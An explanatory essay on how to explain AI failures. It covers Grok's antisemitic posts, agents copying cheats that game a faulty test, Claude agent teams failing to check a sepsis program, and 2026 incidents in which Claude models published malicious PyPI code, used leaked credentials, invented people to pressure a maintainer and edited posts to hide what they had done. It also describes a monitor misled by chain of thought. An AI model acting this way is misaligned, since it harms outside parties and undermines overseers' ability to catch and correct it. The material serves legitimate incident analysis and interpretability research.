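On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the apology, which blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot". The update was active for 16 hours and, according to the apology, was "independent of the underlying language model".

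xAI found the cause by removing parts of Grok's instructions and running other experiments, in an account that Willison (2025) reproduces. It singled out three passages. They told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hateful posts already in a thread.

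These experiments could show that the instructions affected Grok's behavior, but not how much that behavior depended on the model itself. None of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler. Some of the hatred came from users' posts, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting. Something the model had learned must have connected a general instruction to be blunt with praise for Hitler. The failure may have been independent of the model in the sense that the update didn't change the weights, but that doesn't mean any other model would have done the same.

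Musk himself partly blamed the model. Maginative, a technology news site, quotes a post in which he described spending several hours on the system prompt and complained that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". This is compatible with xAI's account. To see why, suppose someone gave the same threads to Grok and to another model, with and without the three passages, and counted hateful replies per 100,000:

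| | Without the passages | With the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 200 |
| Another model | 1 | 3 |

In this invented example, removing the passages prevents 199 of the 200 replies and replacing the model prevents 197. The passages therefore account for 99.5% of the failures and the model for 98.5%. These figures add up to more than 100% because most of the failures occur only when both causes are present, so there is no single answer to what share belongs to the model. Under Halpern's definition of an actual cause, the passages and the model would each have a responsibility of 1 for a reply that required both.

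xAI's account covers only the top row. There is some evidence that models differ in the relevant way, from ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, used more than 25,000 chats to compare how models responded to antisemitic and extremist content. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS. The ADL ran this comparison months after the incident and didn't test the three passages, so the scores can't fill in the bottom row. They do make it harder to believe that Grok's own dispositions contributed nothing.

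Component analysis could have helped explain how mild instructions had such an extreme effect. Researchers could run the same thread with and without the passages and look for features that change, such as one similar to the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o. If the passages activated a similar feature in Grok, and suppressing it stopped the hateful replies, that would explain the effect. xAI would still have needed the experiments on the prompt to know which lines to remove.

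The incident also caused a failure in Grok 4, released days later. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison quotes. xAI changed the prompts to prevent this, but The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports that the company promised "a fix to the underlying model" for Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions before answering.

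### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a group of agents, the text that triggers a failure can come from another copy of the same model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to bypass the tests or write special code for them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

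In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the label on the same cheat, and cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was included stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

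Agents could start cheating without a bad example in their record. Vaid told some lone agents, whose record was empty, that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their record was empty and they weren't told this.

The weights were the same throughout, but these agents received different text, unlike the two identical copies in the earlier argument about internals. Component analysis therefore has a difference in activations to explain. Vaid considers two explanations. The acceptance label may act as permission, and the effect of changing the label supports this. Alternatively, the record may show agents a method that works, which would explain why they also copied rejected cheats.

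To look for a representation of permission, Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The probe's scores were scaled so that 0 was the average for agents working alone and 1 was the average for agents told that cheating was allowed. Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61), and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap considerably, so the label's effect on the probe score is uncertain. To test whether the model acted on what the probe detected, Vaid would have to patch the probe's direction with its value from a run with an empty record and check whether the model cheated less.

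Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent cheated by design in every round, 64 always submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test, and the other 191 were free to choose. On one problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of free agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the planted cheater can't have caused all of the early cheating, because 11% is about 21 agents and only six could see its code. Seeing honest code fail may have caused some of the rest, since that raised cheating from zero to 14% in a separate experiment. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

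Researchers can't predict how far a cheat will spread by studying one agent. Suppose an agent copies a neighbour's cheat with probability p and each agent has n neighbours. Early on, each cheater leads to about np new ones. If p is 0.1, cheating tends to die out with six neighbours, where np is 0.6, and to grow with 20, where np is 2. Researchers might learn p by studying the model, but n depends on how the agents are connected.

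### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents. They asked either one agent or a team to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

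The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging a patient cost $500, so the average could not be lower than:

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would sacrifice. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6.

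Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than the teams' did. Once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. This suggests that less checking caused the gap, but a correlation can't prove it. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

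The researchers' attempts to fix the problem are better evidence. They had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and write a safety specification for the whole team. Together, these measures reliably brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, while group chats and peer reviews did not. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, the same two measures worked for most models, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well. The checking behaviours consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7.

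If a coder noticed that the program was missing patients and did nothing, a probe or a natural language autoencoder might reveal whether it represented the problem as serious or as someone else's job. But a coder that never ran the complete program didn't know about the missed patients, so its activations can't contain a warning that it ignored. Developers also usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, which was dangerous here because of how the manager divided the work.

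### Looking inside several agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven frameworks for building teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and, with six human annotators, developed a taxonomy of failures. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. A later dataset applies the taxonomy to 1,642 transcripts, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

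The possible failures depend on how the agents are arranged. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of the 14 failure types, such as losing the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures appear only when agents serve different people or hold private information. A company could therefore create a new kind of failure by rearranging agents without changing their weights.

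Some researchers have begun to apply interpretability to whole groups of agents. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025), a position paper, proposes tracing collective failures to components inside the agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a working method. The researchers recorded activations at the end of each agent's public messages, in runs where some agents were colluding, and trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. The probe then scores each new agent. As a check, they trained another probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it did little better than chance.

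A probe like this might catch colluders whose messages look innocent. It seems less suited to detecting diffusion of responsibility, where no agent is hiding anything. It also requires access to every agent's activations, which nobody will have if the agents belong to different companies. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) suggests another source of evidence, the traces that agents leave in a shared environment. Vaid's record of submissions is an example, and an investigator could follow a cheat through it without examining any model's internals.

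### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex engineered systems, has long argued that a system can be dangerous even when each of its parts is sound. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her theory most fully. In the trade magazine *Control*, she said that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed". The parts work, but they interact in a way that nobody planned for.

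One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander's legs had sensors to detect the ground, so that its computer could shut off the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors could briefly give a false signal. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements didn't include it. The software most likely stored the false signal and switched off the engines when it began checking for a landing, about 40 metres above the surface. Investigators couldn't confirm this because the lander sent no data on the way down. If they were right, the sensors and the software each did what their specifications required, and making either more reliable would not have saved the lander.

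Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability. Engineers first state what must never happen, such as the engines stopping in the air, and then ask what in the system prevents it. For PocketOS, one such rule would be that no single command may destroy both the live data and the backups, and by Crane's account, nothing enforced it. This analysis identifies a serious fault without reference to Claude's weights. The same analysis applies to tests, since misconfigured test environments contributed to cybersecurity incidents in 2026.

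Her account is harder to apply to the model itself. Investigators could compare the lander's sensors with a specification, but nobody has written one for an attention head. People who say that every part of an AI system worked as designed have therefore usually checked only the parts that somebody designed. A reference implementation can show that a particular copy of Claude computed the correct outputs for its weights, which rules out a serving bug but not the possibility that different weights would have behaved better.

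### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader claim in March 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main argument concerns misuse:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts that aren't in the text. A phishing email can be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the malicious part on the page it links to.
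2. The model that writes the email doesn't see that page.
3. To avoid helping with phishing, the model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming email. They make exceptions, such as sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also say the argument is weaker for accidents and cheating on tests. One reason may be that an agent can often find the information it lacks. A model can't inspect a phisher's website, but a coding agent may well be able to check what a storage volume contains before deleting it.

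Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This can be put in terms of expected harm. If P(s) is how often a model meets setting s, then:

expected harm = Σₛ P(s) × P(harm | model, s) × severity(s)

Operators can change which settings a model is used in and how severe any damage is, while developers can change how likely the model is to cause harm in each setting. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Replacing gpt-5.6-luna with Opus 5.5 in those experiments would have prevented nearly all the cheating without changing the shared record.

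A model that does well in one setting may do badly in another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news recommender. Vaid also cites a study in which another Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So we need some idea of where people will use two models before we call one safer. Component analysis could make such comparisons more reliable if researchers used it to find a mechanism that produces the same failure in many settings. For example, if a representation of permission causes cheating both in teams and in agents working alone, weakening it should reduce cheating in both.

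## What internal analysis showed in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability, and Anthropic examined both their activations and their transcripts to find out why. This is probably the fullest test so far of whether interpretability can explain a serious failure outside the laboratory. The incidents occurred in evaluation runs that reached the real internet, rather than in commercial use, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's released models. But the models acted on real systems over more than a thousand steps, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

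### What happened

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, a model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, which required it to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new packages. The model used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database.
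- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, in four separate runs. In the worst of them, it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
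- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented this, and it went on to gain control of an outsider's machine.

Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case later than the others and has studied it less.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July, though unlike Anthropic it had opened the internet connection deliberately. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused,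 and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack, but it has seen milder problems elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction on data.

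### How Anthropic investigated

Anthropic's researchers read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes between actions. They also paused the transcripts at many points and asked the model questions, such as whether it might be affecting real people. Both methods depend on what the model reports about itself, and the wording of the questions influenced the answers.

*Resampling* relies less on the model's account. The researchers edited a transcript, ran the model again from that point and counted how often it still took the harmful action. When a replay lasted several turns, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses, so the replay could differ from what would have happened with the real tools.

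To look inside the models, the researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into written descriptions, and the *template lens*, or T-lens. The template lens is based on a large collection of text. For each word w, the researchers average the activations that occur just before the word:

t(w) = mean of h over all positions just before w

The lens then scores a word w by how closely an activation h from the transcript resembles the template t(w). A high score for "perhaps" means that the model is in a state like those that usually come before "perhaps", even if it writes something else. The lens might therefore detect doubts that the model doesn't express. But it scores one word at a time, so it can't show what the doubt is about, such as whether the internet is real or merely whether the next command will work.

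Language models classified most of the transcripts and answers, and the researchers could not check every label. Anthropic therefore relies more on differences between conditions than on any single percentage.

### Evidence judged alone and in context

Mythos 5 correctly recognised that its exercise was a simulation, but it kept describing its surroundings as simulated after it reached the real internet. To test whether it could tell the difference, the researchers showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated only about 1% as evidence of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%.

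This comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while nobody had asked the original model. However, excluding the cases where the original model took no position only raises its figure to about 1.5%.

A more serious objection is that context should affect how anyone reads evidence. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, and the exercise really had begun in a simulation. Suppose the model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each output is twice as likely if the internet is real. After ten independent outputs, the odds that it is real are:

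(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3

This is a probability of about 91%, so even a strong initial belief should not last long. But the outputs weren't independent, because a simulation that could convincingly imitate one website could probably imitate others. Each further output should therefore count for less. This justifies some scepticism, but it doesn't justify treating signs of reality as further proof of a simulation, which Mythos 5 often did. When security scanners installed its package, for example, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

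The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, around action 70 of 1,881, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 this share had fallen to about 15%. It dropped almost to zero after a *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the model's long working history, and was still near zero when the model published the package. After a later compaction it rose to about 40%. The weights were the same throughout, so the changes must have come from the text the model was processing.

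The result shows a limit of studying a model on isolated inputs. Researchers studying how Mythos 5 classifies single tool outputs might accurately identify a mechanism that recognises real systems quite well, but this wouldn't predict how the model classified the same outputs a thousand actions into a task.

Not all of the model's answers could have been honest. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged possible harm, they asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

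### What changed the models' behaviour

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. The researchers tested this by resampling from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When the evidence was stronger, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. Its stated belief therefore probably had little to do with its decision at that point.

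The model's belief about whether the destination was real did affect its behavior once the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers added a line that plainly identified the destination as a live machine on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The position of an instruction in the transcript mattered too. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

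| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could evidently understand and follow the instruction, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to override it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The company suspects the effect also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

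Resampling pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7. The model had already written that the company was real, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing a long-established business barely changed how often the model went on to access the company's systems, from 69% of runs to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's assumption that it had permission seems to have mattered much more than whether the company was real.

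The internal research model had no way to give up. When the researchers gave it a way to do so without penalty, it abandoned the task in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original run may also make the model look more cautious than it was. It stopped in that run when it recognised a real company, but in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When the researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the environment was real, it stopped every time.

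All of these models attacked outsiders, but resampling separated three causes without anyone examining a component: a mistaken assumption about permission, the lack of a way to quit, and a failure to keep following an instruction. A researcher who began by looking for the component responsible for attacking real systems could easily have treated these causes as one.

It could also make component analysis easier by supplying the matched runs that Aghzal and colleagues struggled to obtain for a web agent. A transcript with a reminder three turns back and the same transcript without it would be a suitable pair for studying the next action. Researchers could patch activations between them to see which attention heads carry the reminder and why it often has too little effect. The published assessment doesn't include such an experiment.

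### What the internal tools added

Anthropic used interpretability tools mainly to check whether Mythos 5 internally represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens gave elevated scores to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, although no such words appeared in the text. The rate in matched control sentences was 8.2%. Most of this signal would therefore have been present anyway, and the rest could reflect uncertainty about something else.

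The NLA evidence looks stronger. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them (19%) an NLA description contained a signal that the environment was real. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text mentioned reality, because the NLA might only have been repeating that text. But Anthropic gives no comparable rate for a run in a simulated environment, and NLAs sometimes invent details, so it's hard to know how unusual 19% is.

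The word "real" is also ambiguous. At one point Mythos 5 referred to a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real payment page that had loaded. This could mean that the model represented the company behind the page as real, or only that a proper page had loaded instead of an error message.

The researchers also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They counted an answer if descriptions of rationalisation, such as one about building a justification for continuing, covered at least ten of its tokens in at least three out of five attempts. Only 103 answers (4%) met this standard. Anthropic offers a benign reading of these cases. The model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued the task afterwards, so the NLA may simply have described the text accurately.

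The researchers had a comparison group for the internal research model, which they asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not and then continued, and 10 of these answers met the same standard for rationalisation. No reliable signal appeared in answers where it accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This difference is weaker evidence if the comparison group was small. The model said it would not attack a real target and then did not continue in only 15 answers. If those were the comparison group, a rate of 10 in 210 would produce no signals about 48% of the time.

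Anthropic considers the internal evidence for Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements failed to reflect its internal state. That seems right. The internal results are consistent with the model's contradictory answers, but those answers were already good reason to doubt what it said about itself.

Even a reliable NLA reading would have left the attack largely unexplained. If Mythos 5 did represent the internet as real at all 44 actions, its written reasoning would be misleading. But the resampling results suggest that recognising the internet as real was often not enough to stop it, so researchers would still need to find out what made it continue.

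Neither tool traces an activation to the attention heads or feed-forward layers that produced it. Anthropic also doesn't report altering the signals for reality or rationalisation to see whether the model would stop. The investigation examined the model's internal activations but didn't attribute the failure to any component.

### The revised account of July

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July. It called them closer to operational failures and concluded that Claude attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and *recklessness* (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

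The July explanation relied on what the models wrote about their situation, and Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than resampling or internal tools. That is a sensible general policy, but in this investigation relying on written reasoning led to the mistake. The correction came mainly from resampling and from the comparison with isolated evidence. Without the internal results, the case for biased reasoning and recklessness would be almost as strong.

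The same reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a system that reviews transcripts after a run. In a test, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the chain of thought, which led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought.

### Looking for a cause in training

Biased reasoning and recklessness describe how the models behaved but don't explain why. To look for the cause, the researchers built 12 scenarios that encouraged biased reasoning and ran each one five times on every model. A grader scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 1.7 for the newer Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Most older models did worse than Mythos 5, scoring between about 4.5 and 5.9, so a general tendency towards biased reasoning doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved worst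 when the researchers recreated the attacks.

Milder forms of the same behaviour had appeared in training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying its environment was simulated. This was true, since the websites were imitations. Many cases came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The model could have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, but the rate of such excuses fell during training, which is evidence against training having steadily rewarded them.

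The best evidence comes from changing the training. Anthropic had developed tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, then released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. Later, the researchers resumed training from a midway checkpoint, which had an average score of 5.2, using a larger set of such tasks. The resulting model scored 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

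Anthropic now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake that probably contributed to the problem, but it could not identify a single root cause. Its evidence comes from comparing training runs and their data. OpenAI's explanation of the goblins also relied on such comparisons, and neither company needed to identify a circuit to find something in training that it could change.

### AISI's investigation

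*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is AISI's analysis of the attempted attack on the open-source project. AISI and Anthropic exchanged findings during their investigations, so the two weren't completely separate, but each organisation published its own analysis. AISI based its conclusions on written reasoning, direct questions and edited replays.

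The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced its history with a summary and added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs.

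Anthropic had found that a single clear line could stop the original PyPI plan. Placement may explain the difference, since Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output and AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. This would fit the results for the scope reminder. But in AISI's replay the model had already acted against the maintainer, which could also have made it harder to stop.

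The researchers also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which is essentially Anthropic's diagnosis. The researchers' case for it doesn't depend on activations.

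Both organisations also built simulated versions of the attacks to compare models.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 was the worst of these models in both tests. The figures for newer models are very different, partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as creating a fake identity, and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour. A developer would get quite different answers from the two tests about how much of the problem remained.

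Why the newer models did better is also disputed. Anthropic suggested in September that changes to training were responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The disagreement remained when both organisations published assessments of the AISI incident in October, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Internal methods could help resolve it. Researchers could suppress the newer models' representation of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether they attack more often.

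*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) covers nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), the assessment describes severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic's September assessment of its own incidents was milder and found no attempt to conceal evidence and no coordination between agents. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone publicly challenged it. One agent also left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents used what it had left behind. A careful investigation of a model in one setting can therefore miss behaviour that appears in another.

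Anthropic built Mythos 5 and AISI ran the evaluation that went wrong, so both have an interest in how people interpret these events. Each has arranged a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. In October, AISI was still sharing transcripts with METR, which had not yet reported its findings.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

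*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its priorities now include detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

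Written reasoning may become less informative, which is one reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Methods that depend on what a model writes, including those used in much of the work on the 2026 incidents, would then be less useful.

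Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples of investigations that now need interpretability, and argues that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on what in its context influenced the decision. For Mythos 5, edited replays have identified several of the contextual influences, but it is still uncertain what the model represented about its targets at the time.

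## Arguments for isolated and for contextual explanation

The debate over studying AI models by breaking them into components is part of a much older dispute about whether taking a complicated system apart is a good way to explain it. Some researchers think studying a model's parts is the best way to understand its failures, wherever they occur. Others think studying the parts explains little without also considering the larger patterns they form or the surroundings in which the model acts. Arguments on both sides tend to prove less than they seem to, because showing that a kind of explanation is difficult or incomplete does not show that it is impossible.

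### Systems that come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, worked out when people can study a system one part at a time. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in hours, but those of different rooms take days to even out.

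Suppose two equal spaces exchange heat at a rate r. The temperature gap D between them then shrinks like this:

dD/dt = −2rD

The gap halves every ln 2 / (2r) hours. If r is 1 per hour between cubicles, that takes about 21 minutes. If r is 0.01 per hour between rooms, it takes about 35 hours, so someone could study one room for an afternoon and ignore the rest of the building.

Simon calls a system like this *nearly decomposable*. The interactions between its parts are weaker than those within each part, but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only in aggregate. After a few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to describe the temperature of the whole building.

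Simon argues that very few conceivable systems have this property but many natural ones do, because complex things evolve much faster when evolution can assemble them from smaller parts that are already stable. Training a language model has no obvious equivalent, because it adjusts all the weights together. Simon also warned that we might largely fail to understand complex systems that lack this property.

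*Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, builds on Simon's idea to describe how scientists find mechanisms. Scientists break a capacity into simpler ones (*decomposition*) and assign each of these to a part of the system (*localisation*). Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposability as a matter of degree. The strategy works best when a part's behaviour depends mainly on what happens inside it, and less well when that behaviour depends largely on the rest of the system.

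Language models seem to fall between systems whose parts can be explained in isolation and systems whose parts can be explained only in context. In the Mary and John circuit, Kadu and colleagues found that one attention head had nearly the same effect whether or not they had altered another head that feeds it. But some heads change what they do when others stop working (self-repair), and neighbouring layers often partly cancel each other's effects.

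Little besides text passes between a model and its surroundings, and an investigator can record that text. But the link between them isn't weak in Simon's sense, since one line in a log can change which storage volume an agent deletes. Investigators can therefore isolate the model to study what it did with a recorded input, but they need to account for its surroundings to predict what it will do next.

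### Anticipating behaviour in new contexts

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers come to understand a whole model by analysing its components, although critics often say that this analysis misses the whole. Kästner and Crook contrast component analysis with tools that explain one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. Nobody can test a model on every possible input, so developers need to know how its parts work together to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

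One example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the classification shows that CLIP relied on the label, but not why. CLIP made the mistake because it contains neurons that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about these neurons can predict similar mistakes with other labels.

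This is a good example of how developers can use a finding about components to anticipate a failure that tests miss. However, the failure involves only one image and one output, without the many steps that make agents hard to study. Developers can learn from the neurons what kind of input is risky, but not how often it will turn up. Kästner and Crook concede that mechanistic analysis can't precisely predict every effect of deploying a model in a particular setting. They claim only that it provides more general knowledge than explaining decisions one by one.

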